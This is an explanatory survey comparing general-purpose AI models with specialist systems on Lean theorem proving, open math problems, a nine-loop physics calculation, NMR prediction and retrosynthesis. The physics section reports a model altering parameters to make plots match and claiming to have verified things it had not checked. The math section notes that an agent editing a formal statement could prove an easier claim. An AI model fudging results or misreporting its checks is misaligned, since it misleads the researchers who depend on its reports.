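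When it runs, the prover works with two other models. Suppose the task is to prove that *n*⁵ − *n* is divisible by 30 for every whole number *n*. A language model that ByteDance developed from its general-purpose Doubao-Seed-1.6 writes a proof in English. A translation model turns this into a Lean sketch, which here might contain three lemmas (*n*⁵ − *n* is divisible by 2, by 3 and by 5) and a short argument that combines them. Each lemma has the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes Lean accept the lemma provisionally so that it can check the combining argument first. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the translation model repairs the sketch. If it can do neither, the system treats the lemma as a new problem and breaks it up in the same way.

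The Seed team compared several provers on PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from past years of the Putnam, an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. AlphaProof solved 56%, using about 500 chip-days per problem on Google's AI chips. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88%, using about 10 chip-days per problem on Nvidia's H20 chips. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 13%, but with only 64 attempts per problem, which is far less computation.

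Axiom Math has published less about how its AxiomProver works. In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields*, Ono and Zhang (2026) explain that it takes a problem in English or Lean and returns one file with the formal statement and another with the proof. It can handle some research mathematics. Given only an English statement of the main theorem in the number theory paper *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), AxiomProver produced a proof that Lean accepted. The proof looked nothing like the one in the published paper, and the mathematicians had to work out how to present the argument to human readers.

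These specialist systems also draw on general-purpose models. Seed-Prover gets its English proofs from a descendant of a general-purpose model, and AlphaProof got its exercises from Gemini.

### A general coding agent doing the same job

A Lean proof is a program, so an agent that can write and debug software can also try to write proofs. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this by connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to Lean. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 with no further training.

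The agent writes part of a proof and runs Lean, which returns an error message or a list of what remains to be proved. It may then look up a theorem in the library, try several alternatives for the line that failed, and run Lean again. For help with the mathematics, it can call Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write a proof in English. Gemini checks each draft three times and revises it until all three checks pass or Gemini has made 20 attempts. Claude can also call another language model when it gets stuck. The results count as unaided because all of these models are general-purpose and Lean is only a checker, although people built the surrounding tools for this job.

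A general-purpose model also has an advantage when the formal statement is wrong. Lean defines subtraction for natural numbers so that 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is therefore false in Lean, because the left side equals 3 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. A dedicated prover typically has to try to prove both the statement and its negation. Liu and colleagues observed their agent detect and correct a wrong statement while working on it. This is useful in research, but the corrections need checking, since an agent allowed to edit the statement could prove something easier than what the mathematician wanted.

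### The 2025 Putnam problems

The 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam competition were new, so memorisation is much less of a concern than with PutnamBench. Liu and colleagues disabled internet search and compared their agent's results with those of three dedicated provers. The totals below come from the times they report for each problem.

| | Solved | Hours for the ten problems all four solved | Hours for B4 | Hours for A5 |
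|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 10 | 19.6 | not solved | not solved |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | 34.0 | 2.0 | not solved |
| AxiomProver | 12 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 25.7 | 5.1 | 34.0 |

The general agent matched the best specialist's score and was faster than AxiomProver on seven of the 12 problems, even though it worked sequentially. Liu and colleagues allowed about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, or about $1,800 in total. The Seed team allowed up to 40 chip-days per problem, which would be $960 at a dollar per chip-hour. The specialists evidently weren't much cheaper, though nobody has published full costs for all four systems.

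The perfect score slightly overstates the agent's performance, because Liu and colleagues adapted their method to one of the test problems, A5, after seeing it fail. Without that change the score was 11. The agent had repeatedly got stuck on the problem's central lemma, which is that alternating permutations are the most common among those in question. Liu and colleagues suspected that the agent was drifting from its goal because its working record was very long. They gave the lemma to a separate agent, which got a hint from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 before writing the Lean proof.

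Claude solved 11 of the 12 problems with the tool that supplies Gemini's English proofs, but only four without it. Its main difficulty must therefore have been finding the proofs rather than expressing them in Lean. Seed-Prover also begins with an English proof. If finding the argument is most of the work, a specialist's skill with Lean is less of an advantage than it might seem. General-purpose models also improve at finding arguments every few months.

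The comparison dates from January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is now several generations old. Later evidence on formal proof comes from separate projects, not a shared set of problems that every system attempted. In the January paper, two human experts worked with the agent for just under two weeks to formalise one recent result about the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities in more than 8,000 lines of Lean. By late September, Claude had produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working mostly on its own, according to 央广网's *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Mathematicians had expected this to take them years.

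### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Unlike a Putnam problem, an open problem may have no proof, and finding one may require knowledge of particular research papers. The Seed team wrote in December 2025 that Seed-Prover was still some way from helping with frontier research, partly because progress there depends on combining ideas from many papers. It had solved 15 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's long list, but the team considered those relatively simple.

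DeepMind had already used language models to make mathematical discoveries by a different route, with FunSearch (2023), which placed a general model inside a search program. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap round the edges. In two dimensions the answer is four of the nine points. As the number of dimensions grows, there are soon far too many possible choices to check.

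FunSearch used the model to write short computer programs that build sets of points, rather than to list the points directly. An evaluator ran each program, checked that its set followed the rules, and counted the points. The best programs went back into the prompt as examples, and the model wrote new variations on them. After a very large number of rounds, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to longer programs and used stronger Gemini models. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known, which dated from 1969.

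Both systems ran a general model inside a specialised loop. People chose the problem and wrote the evaluator, and the model's weights never changed. The method works only if a computer can score an attempt. It can find a large cap set, for example, but it can't show that no larger one exists, because that requires a proof.

### Open problems in 2026

During 2026, general-purpose models began to produce such proofs themselves. The year's first big test was First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems that 11 mathematicians had taken from their own research. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, withdrew a claim to one solution and thought that at least five others were likely to be correct.

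By the summer the models were solving well-known problems. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an employee had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude showed that at least 67.2% of these points satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%, but it didn't prove the full hypothesis.

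OpenAI's next release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. Each problem had been open for at least a decade. The results include the first example of a non-sofic group and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. OpenAI said finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. People then wrote up the solutions with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each.

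On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Most attempts began with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

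The model achieved its 9% success rate on problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, and each failed attempt cost very little. That rate would be poor in a contest, but here it better indicates how cheaply the model can search for problems within its reach than how likely it is to solve any particular one.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction the other two relied on. Lean would have caught a mistake like that. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that Lean can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

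Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, signed an open letter in September arguing that companies were using open problems to measure their models while neglecting understanding, originality and proper credit. 央广网 reports that OpenAI responded by appointing an advisory group of nine mathematicians. The objection matters less when comparing general-purpose models with dedicated provers, since the provers also produce proofs rather than understanding.

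### Points at distance one

One result from 2026 is an especially good example of how breadth might help. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to determine how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart.

If the points form a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Every pair involves two points, so there are nearly 2*n* pairs. Now shrink the spacing to 1/5. Two points are at distance 1 if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 neighbours for each point:

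- (±5, 0) and (0, ±5), which gives four
- (±3, ±4) and (±4, ±3), which gives eight

The number of pairs rises to nearly 6*n*. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, so Erdős could make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of *n* by choosing the spacing well. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and for almost 80 years most people who worked on the problem believed him.

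OpenAI's model found sets of points with more unit distances than Erdős thought possible. A suitably scaled square grid has many unit distances because of how whole numbers factorise once one allows numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model built its sets using richer number systems from class field towers, a topic in advanced algebraic number theory. The most important idea, to look for a better arrangement in these number systems, came from the model.

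TensorFeed, an AI news site, argues that only a broadly trained model would have done this, because a system trained on combinatorial geometry alone would have had no reason to try class field towers, and one trained on number theory alone would have had no reason to work on points in the plane. The argument has some merit, but number theory was already part of Erdős's argument, so the two subjects were closer than the site suggests. The argument also supports only breadth within mathematics, since training on all of mathematics and nothing else would have covered both subjects. The result therefore counts against confining a system to one branch of mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model needed any training in history or law.

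### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and passed a machine check.

The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are linear rules that turn each vector into another vector and never stretch one by more than some fixed factor. An invariant subspace is a part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. The origin alone and the whole space are trivial examples. In a finite-dimensional complex space of two or more dimensions, every operator also has a nontrivial one. This is because every matrix has an eigenvector, a vector that it only multiplies by a number, so it maps the line through that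 vector into itself. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where vectors can be infinite lists of numbers and still have well-defined lengths and angles, also has a nontrivial invariant subspace.

An operator on an infinite-dimensional space may have no eigenvectors. For example, the shift operator, which turns the list (*a*, *b*, *c*, …) into (0, *a*, *b*, …), has none. But it does have an invariant subspace, because any list that starts with 0 turns into another list that starts with 0.

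A counterexample must have no invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Applying an operator *T* repeatedly to a nonzero vector *x* gives *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on. The linear combinations of these vectors, together with everything they come arbitrarily close to, form an invariant subspace. For a counterexample, this subspace must be the whole space for every nonzero *x*. The shift passes this test for (1, 0, 0, …) but fails it for (0, 1, 0, …), since every vector it produces from there has a zero in the first position.

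In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators that pass the test for every *x*, but only in Banach spaces, which are more general and need not have a notion of angle. Claude found one for Hilbert space. It built the operator from many small blocks, each acting somewhat like a shift, and coupled them so that no vector stays confined to a smaller closed subspace. Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal Claude research model. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

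A computer check can confirm a proof of a formal statement even if that statement doesn't match the intended problem. The difference mattered here because a counterexample in a Banach space would not have been new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore traced every definition in the statement back to Lean's standard library and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert space. The auditors rebuilt the 3,753-line proof and ran it through three independent checkers. When they made the statement false by removing the word "closed", Lean rejected the proof. The theorem contradicts the answer claimed in two papers from 2023, one of them by Enflo.

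### A nine-loop calculation in physics

Some problems are hard because they require so much calculation. In particle physics, a scattering amplitude gives the probability that colliding particles will produce a particular outcome. Physicists approximate it in stages called loops, and each extra loop makes the answer more precise but multiplies the work. Most calculations stop at two or three loops. Lance Dixon's group went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023 for six particles in planar *N* = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified model physicists use to try out methods.

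In *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, Dixon and Liu (2023) used a mathematical correspondence to convert an eight-loop result for a different quantity into part of the eight-loop amplitude, then worked out the rest. Dixon thought that calculating nine loops directly would be too hard.

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, challenged AI companies to calculate a nine-loop scattering amplitude with computing resources an academic could afford. He later explained in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic, that he had wanted a problem that was hard to compute, because nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea will be to find. Anthropic had the answer by the end of the month. According to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), its physicists gave Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, a one-sentence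 description of the problem and then asked only for a progress report every few hours.

Claude used an existing method called the bootstrap, which starts from a general form for the answer and uses physical laws to eliminate possibilities. As a toy version, suppose the answer has the form *f*(*x*) = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² and three facts are known:

1. *f*(0) = 0, so *a* = 0.
2. *f* has the same value at *x* and 1 − *x*, so *f*(1) = 0 and *c* = −*b*.
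3. *f*(½) = 1, so *b*/4 = 1 and *b* = 4.

This leaves *f*(*x*) = 4*x*(1 − *x*), which no one calculated directly. The nine-loop answer has more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients, compared with two in *f*(*x*). Claude found them by two independent routes, and all the coefficients matched. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and one used 96 processors for about a week. Dixon checked the result.

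Claude didn't invent a method. Dixon pointed out that it mostly used tools physicists had developed, and that a real breakthrough would be for AI to propose new physical principles. Von Hippel's *It Got to My Field* (2026) mentions that another group got most of the same result at about the same time, with much less help from AI. He also estimates that at least 90% of the computing cost went on running the language model rather than on the calculation, so a human programmer could have done it with about a tenth of the computation. Anthropic paid him for the guest post and he hasn't seen Claude's logs, but he notes that other scientists can easily test the claim because the model is public.

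The lack of supervision is the more impressive part. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a smaller calculation, which he compared to a project for a second-year graduate student. It took two weeks and 110 drafts. Claude altered parameters to make plots match, said it had verified things it hadn't checked, and based the whole paper on a wrong formula until Schwartz noticed. Von Hippel doubts that AI could have done the nine-loop calculation even six months earlier. However, the nine-loop problem was unusually easy to check, so fudged results would have been more likely to be caught.

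### How general were these models?

The nine-loop result is the clearest case, since Fable 5.1 is an ordinary commercial model. Astra is nearly as clear a case, since Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it in September as GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose product. However, an internal version produced the ten results, and it may have differed from the one customers got.

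Much less is public about the other models. TensorFeed lists the model that solved the unit distance problem as having no scaffolding specific to mathematics, but scaffolding is what surrounds a model when it runs, not part of its training. Anthropic calls the model that wrote the invariant subspace paper a research model. OpenAI began training one internal model on 28 August, and within a month it had solved more than 100 long-open problems, according to 央广网. That model may have produced the October manuscripts. Neither company has published how much of these models' training consisted of mathematics.

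The general-purpose models were probably trained heavily on mathematics. Developers can use Lean to reward them for correct proofs, as with Seed-Prover, and a company that wants to solve open problems has good reason to do so. The results of 2026 therefore show that a broad model can beat anything the dedicated provers have published. They don't show whether a model trained equally hard on mathematics alone would have done as well, and none of these companies has reported building one.

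## Chemistry: reading NMR spectra and planning syntheses

Chemistry has no equivalent of Lean, so chemists have to confirm a new compound's structure with instruments and test a planned synthesis in the laboratory. Good training data are also scarce. Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) points out that reaction data include few failed experiments, come in inconsistent formats and are often behind paywalls. Specialist software has lost its lead in one common task, predicting NMR spectra, even though these conditions might be expected to favor it. The results for planning syntheses are more mixed.

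### What an NMR spectrum shows

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy is the standard way to check the structure of a small molecule. The chemist dissolves a sample, puts it in a strong magnet and exposes it to radio waves. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms, and of the 1% or so of carbon atoms that are carbon-13, respond at frequencies that depend slightly on the atoms around them. Each chemically distinct hydrogen or carbon therefore produces its own signal. A hydrogen signal has four useful features:

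- **Shift:** its position on the spectrum, in parts per million (ppm) of the spectrometer's frequency. Nearby oxygen atoms, for example, raise it.
- **Area:** proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce the signal.
- **Splitting:** a hydrogen with *n* equivalent hydrogens on neighbouring atoms usually gives *n* + 1 lines.
- **Spacing:** the distance between those lines, in hertz, which chemists call the coupling constant.

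Chemists usually read only the shifts from a routine carbon spectrum.

Suppose a compound has the formula C₄H₈O₂. Its carbon spectrum has peaks at 171, 60, 21 and 14 ppm, and its hydrogen spectrum has three signals: four lines at 4.12 ppm with area 2, a single line at 2.05 ppm with area 3, and three lines at 1.26 ppm with area 3. A chemist could work out the structure as follows:

1. Four carbons with no rings or double bonds would carry ten hydrogens. This compound has eight, so it has one ring or double bond. The carbon peak at 171 ppm is typical of a carbon with a double bond to oxygen (C=O) in an acid or ester.
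2. The signal at 1.26 ppm comes from a CH₃ group with two neighbouring hydrogens, and the one at 4.12 ppm from a CH₂ group with three. Together they make an ethyl group, CH₃CH₂. The lines in both signals are about 7 hertz apart, which fits, because two groups that split each other always show the same spacing.
3. The single line at 2.05 ppm comes from a CH₃ group with no neighbouring hydrogens.
4. An ethyl group, a CH₃ group and a C=O leave one oxygen atom. Either the ethyl group sits on that oxygen, which makes ethyl acetate, or the CH₃ group does, which makes methyl propanoate.
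5. Hydrogens on a carbon next to this oxygen appear at around 4 ppm. The CH₂ signal is at 4.12 ppm, so the compound is ethyl acetate. In methyl propanoate, the CH₂ signal would be near 2.3 ppm and the single line near 3.7 ppm.

Inverse prediction, or structure elucidation, means working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. Forward prediction starts from a proposed structure and predicts its spectrum, which the chemist can compare with the measured one. The usual input is a SMILES string, which writes a molecule as a line of text. Ethyl acetate, for example, is CCOC(C)=O. Forward prediction is the more routine task, and most chemists already have software for it.

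### Claude against ChemDraw and MestReNova

In June 2026, Anthropic chemist David Kamber tested whether a general-purpose model could match ChemDraw and MestReNova, two programs that he says are on essentially every chemist's desktop. *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026) compares the programs with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 had no fine-tuning specific to chemistry.

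Kamber took 20 new compounds from four preprints and fixed the list before generating any predictions. Five compounds came from each of four families: chloropyridazines; maleimides and ynamides; spiroketones; and sulfonamides that contain silicon. Each tool predicted the spectrum from the compound's SMILES string and the solvent. The Claude models made three predictions per compound because their answers vary, while the two programs, which always give the same answer, ran once. Kamber then paired the predicted peaks with the measured ones to minimize the gaps between them.

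For hydrogen, Opus 4.7 had the lowest average error, 0.079 ppm. An error of that size would put the CH₂ signal of ethyl acetate at about 4.20 ppm instead of 4.12, still easily close enough to rule out methyl propanoate. For carbon, Opus 4.7 and MestReNova were nearly tied, with average errors of 1.37 and 1.48 ppm. Both exceed Kamber's 1.0 ppm limit for a correct carbon peak.

The biggest difference was in the spacing between lines. The Claude models got 80 to 84% of the spacings right to within half a hertz, compared with 26 to 35% for the two programs. ChemDraw tends to fall back on standard values. For example, it gave 12.4 hertz for five of its 31 spacings.

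The older Claude models did worse, especially on one difficult hydrogen in the chloropyridazines. This hydrogen is attached to nitrogen and appears between 6.8 and 7.9 ppm. Opus 4.7 consistently placed it a little too low, Opus 4.6 scattered its predictions over several ppm, and Sonnet 4.6 put it between 10 and 13 ppm.

These results are less decisive than they look. The 20 compounds contain 401 hydrogens, but MestReNova's hydrogen error covers only 267 of them, so it isn't directly comparable with Claude's. The spacing result rests on 33 measured values. Because each family contributes five similar compounds, one systematic mistake can affect a quarter of the test. Anthropic says a proper test would need several hundred compounds from 20 to 30 families.

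Memorisation probably doesn't explain Claude's results. Anthropic says that all four preprints appeared after the models' training data ended. The spiroketone preprint, from 2025, is the oldest and would be the most likely to have been in the training data anyway, but spiroketones were the only family in which MestReNova beat Claude on any compound's hydrogen spectrum.

A more important limitation is that Kamber didn't test any of the neural networks researchers have trained specifically to predict NMR shifts. He tested ChemDraw and MestReNova, the programs chemists use, so his results show that a general-purpose model can replace the standard desktop software for this task. But the comparison that matters for domain restriction is with the best system someone could build for NMR alone, and his results don't show that a general-purpose model beats that.

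### From spectrum to structure

Kamber also tested Opus 4.7 on 15 problems in the harder direction, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. Each problem included the molecular formula and ordinary hydrogen and carbon spectra. The model tried each problem three times and could list up to three candidate structures per attempt, so the right answer may not always have been its first choice.

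The model solved the eight simpler problems on all three attempts. For the seven denser molecules, Kamber also supplied the structure of the starting material the chemists had used. With this hint, the model solved four of the seven on all three attempts and the other three on two of the three. In total, 42 of the 45 attempts succeeded.

The hint helps a lot because most of the starting material usually remains in the product. Without it, the model could keep returning to the same possibilities for the densest molecules and never reach an answer. A chemist checking the product of a known reaction would already have this information, but one identifying an unknown substance would not.

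No specialist system took this part of the test. ChemDraw can't propose structures, and MestReNova only helps to assign peaks to a structure that the user already has. Programs that work out structures from spectra have existed for decades, but they typically need two-dimensional NMR, slower experiments that show which atoms are connected or close to each other. Kamber left those experiments out, along with stereochemistry (the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space), which ordinary one-dimensional spectra can't determine. As a result, the test included no complex natural products, the molecules for which chemists most need these programs.

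### Raw instrument files

For both of these tests, Kamber took the measured peaks from lists that other chemists had published. *Automated processing of raw NMR and LC-MS data with Claude Opus 5* (Kamber, August 2026) started a step earlier, with the instruments' raw files for a single sample from a contract laboratory, and compared the results with the laboratory's own processing.

A raw NMR file records a fading radio signal, which software has to convert into a spectrum and clean up. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Science software, returned a processed spectrum and a table of 18 signals after 23 minutes. The laboratory's operator spent one minute and 49 seconds on the same job. But Claude needed only a short prompt, and a chemist could run many such sessions at once.

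Claude also noticed four broad signals that might come from hydrogens attached to oxygen or nitrogen. It recommended adding heavy water, a standard check that replaces such hydrogens with deuterium and makes their signals disappear. The laboratory had already done this, and Kamber supplied the second file. Claude first reported that all four signals had disappeared. The software's automatic audit found that this contradicted Claude's own table, and Claude corrected the number to two.

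The second measurement, LC-MS, separates a sample into its components and measures the masses of their molecules. Claude could not find software that read the manufacturer's file format, so it worked out the format itself. The program it wrote to read the file reproduced the stored ion totals exactly for all 2,664 scans. Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory's figure was 96.33%, but the close match is partly a coincidence because the two figures count different peaks. If Claude had counted peaks the way the laboratory did, it would have got 98.8%, because five small impurities barely showed up in its data. A chemist would still want to check the result, since a purity test is meant to find impurities like these.

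### ChemIQ and other independent tests

Anthropic ran both of those studies on its own models. An independent test found a similar but less reliable ability in other companies' models. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions about molecules that models have to answer without tools. A program generates the questions, so it is easy to replace them if they leak into training data.

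Models that reasoned at length before answering (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) got 50 to 57% of the questions right at their highest settings, while models that answered at once got 3 to 7%. On one-dimensional NMR problems with at most ten atoms other than hydrogen, the reasoning models found 73 to 94% of the structures. On larger molecules, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only ten out of 50, even with two-dimensional data. The spectra were simulated, whereas real ones contain impurities and overlapping peaks.

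The models' grasp of molecular structure was also shaky. A molecule can have many SMILES strings, depending on which atom comes first. When the researchers switched from the standard string to a random one, o3-mini's accuracy at finding the shortest path between two atoms fell by about 40%. The model evidently relied partly on patterns in the text.

That weakness disappeared in OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5. Runcie ran the test on it and reported in *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence* (2025) that it scored 70.2% overall and made one mistake in 108 shortest-path questions. But it solved only three of the 50 two-dimensional NMR problems, the same number as o3-mini, so understanding SMILES strings better doesn't automatically make a model better at reading spectra.

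Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) consider many of ChemIQ's tasks too easy for current models. Their replacement, *MolecularIQ*, has 5,111 questions, some of which ask for a new molecule with given features, a simple form of molecular design. They tested 38 language models, both general-purpose and chemistry-trained, and concluded that understanding molecular structure was still a critical bottleneck.

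Runcie and colleagues expected models tailored to chemistry to do significantly better than general-purpose ones. Several groups have built chemistry models, mostly to plan syntheses.

### How retrosynthesis works

Retrosynthesis means planning a synthesis backwards. The chemist starts with the target molecule, finds a reaction that would make it from simpler molecules, and repeats the process until every ingredient is something a supplier sells.

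The painkiller paracetamol, for example, is a benzene ring with a hydroxyl group (OH) on one side and an amide group on the other. A chemist planning its synthesis can break the amide on paper, which gives two simpler molecules, 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride. If both are for sale, the plan is finished. If 4-aminophenol isn't, the chemist can make it from 4-nitrophenol, and the route has two steps.

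In most specialist systems, a small neural network trained on reactions from patents suggests single steps, and a search program combines them into routes. Researchers test the two parts separately, as single-step and multi-step retrosynthesis.

The usual single-step test, USPTO-50K, takes its reactions from US patents and typically accepts only one answer per molecule, even though other reactants may also work. For example, acetyl chloride can replace acetic anhydride in the paracetamol reaction, but it would count as wrong if the test listed only the anhydride. Scores therefore partly measure how well a model reproduces the reactions in the patents.

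### Chemistry-trained models and their claimed leads

The chemistry models of 2025 were language models tuned for the field, and their developers reported large leads. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) introduced ether0 in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. It is a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with reinforcement learning on 577,790 chemistry tasks. They reported that it outperformed human experts and the frontier models of the time, and needed less data than specialist systems. *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) described ECNU-ChemGPT, whose first answer was correct on 68.3% of USPTO-50K, and which beat DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also used large-scale reinforcement learning in *RetroDFM-R*, and had chemists judge the model's proposals without knowing which system had made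 them.

The best check on whether these leads have lasted is *When Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues, 2026), from the drug discovery company Insilico Medicine. It tests ether0 and RetroDFM-R against general-purpose models from late 2025, using USPTO-50K and 100 new molecules that appear in no public reaction dataset.

A program called ChemCensor scored each proposal on its precedents in patents, rather than on whether it matched a single right answer. For the paracetamol reaction, it would identify the atoms that react and the groups that must survive unchanged, in this case the hydroxyl group. It would then search 1.4 million patent reactions for examples of the same reaction with a hydroxyl group present. The score runs from 0, for no precedent, to 5, for a precedent that matches a large part of the surrounding structure. Each model made 15 proposals per molecule,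 and the table shows the best proposal's score, averaged over all molecules.

| Model | Type | USPTO-50K | New molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetroDFM-R | chemistry-trained | 4.35 | 1.52 |
| C3LM (Insilico) | chemistry-trained | 4.16 | 1.79 |
| ether0 | chemistry-trained | 2.08 | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general-purpose | 3.37 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | general-purpose | 2.04 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general-purpose | not run in full | 1.80 |
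| Grok 4.1 | general-purpose | not run in full | 1.75 |

RetroDFM-R was far ahead of Claude on the patent reactions, but its lead nearly vanished on the new molecules, where Gemini and Grok overtook it. Much of its advantage seems to have come from familiarity with the kind of reaction found in patents. It also tended to repeat itself, and only 12% of its proposals for the new molecules were both valid and distinct, compared with 70% of Claude's. ether0 still beat GPT-5.2 but lost to the other three general-purpose models. So the leads reported for specialist models in 2025 had largely disappeared within about a year.

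C3LM did better. Insilico built it from a general-purpose model with only 2.6 billion parameters, which scored zero on both tests. The company trained that model on reactions from US patents and 22.7 million more that it had generated from about 3,000 expert-written rules. C3LM practically tied with Gemini 3 Flash on the new molecules, so a company that wants only this ability can evidently get it from a very small model if it has the right data. Drug Target Review reports that Insilico has released a series of compact specialist models and says they lead on more than 70 benchmark tasks in chemistry and biology.

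Conventional retrosynthesis systems such as LocalRetro and RetroKNN scored higher on ChemCensor than any of the language models and were cheaper to run. ChemCensor may favour the conventional systems somewhat, because it searches for precedents in the same kind of patents they were trained on, and a valid but new reaction would score zero.

Insilico reported in August 2026 that it had closed the gap. *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis* (2026) describes a new C3LM, trained on about 45.6 million reactions and prompted to give several different answers at once. It competes with strong conventional systems on the 100 new molecules and beats them in some settings. However, Insilico used ChemCensor's scores as a reward during training. In the earlier paper, Zagribelnyy and colleagues had left models trained this way out of their main comparison,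 because a model trained on a metric will do well on it. The more useful finding may be that C3LM and the conventional systems tend to suggest different reactions, so a chemist would gain from using both.

### Planning whole routes

In July 2026, *URSA* (Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and specialist systems on planning complete routes to new molecules whose routes were unpublished. It found that language models could help with overall strategy but were less reliable than specialist systems at solving the problems. Anthropic had not claimed otherwise, and in June had described its own work on retrosynthesis as still being scoped.

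Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Solvent*, October 2026) reported much better results for language models that can revise their plans. A model proposes a route, and a program checks whether each starting ingredient is in a supplier's catalogue. If 4-aminophenol were missing, for example, the model could add a step that makes it or try another route. The model gets up to five turns. A route counts as successful if every ingredient is for sale and every reaction passes a computer check for plausibility, though passing doesn't guarantee that the reactions would work in a laboratory.

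Solvent itself is a chemistry-trained model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives average success rates over four sets of target molecules.

| Model | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 63.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 63.0% |
| Solvent | 8 billion | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | undisclosed | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | undisclosed | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | undisclosed | 56.5% |
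| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 42.7% |
| R³ (chemistry-trained) | 8 billion | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.2% |

To save money, the researchers ran most of the large models on only 400 of the 1,440 targets, so the gaps of a point or two at the top mean little. The general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 did about as well as Solvent, a model trained specifically for this task, but Solvent has 350 times fewer parameters than Kimi K3. Solvent also beat earlier specialist systems when it could make many attempts. On one set of 190 molecules from patents, it found routes for 97% with the largest search budget, while the best of the older systems found routes for 92%. Wang and colleagues didn't give the general-purpose models the same number of attempts, so those models may well improve with more.

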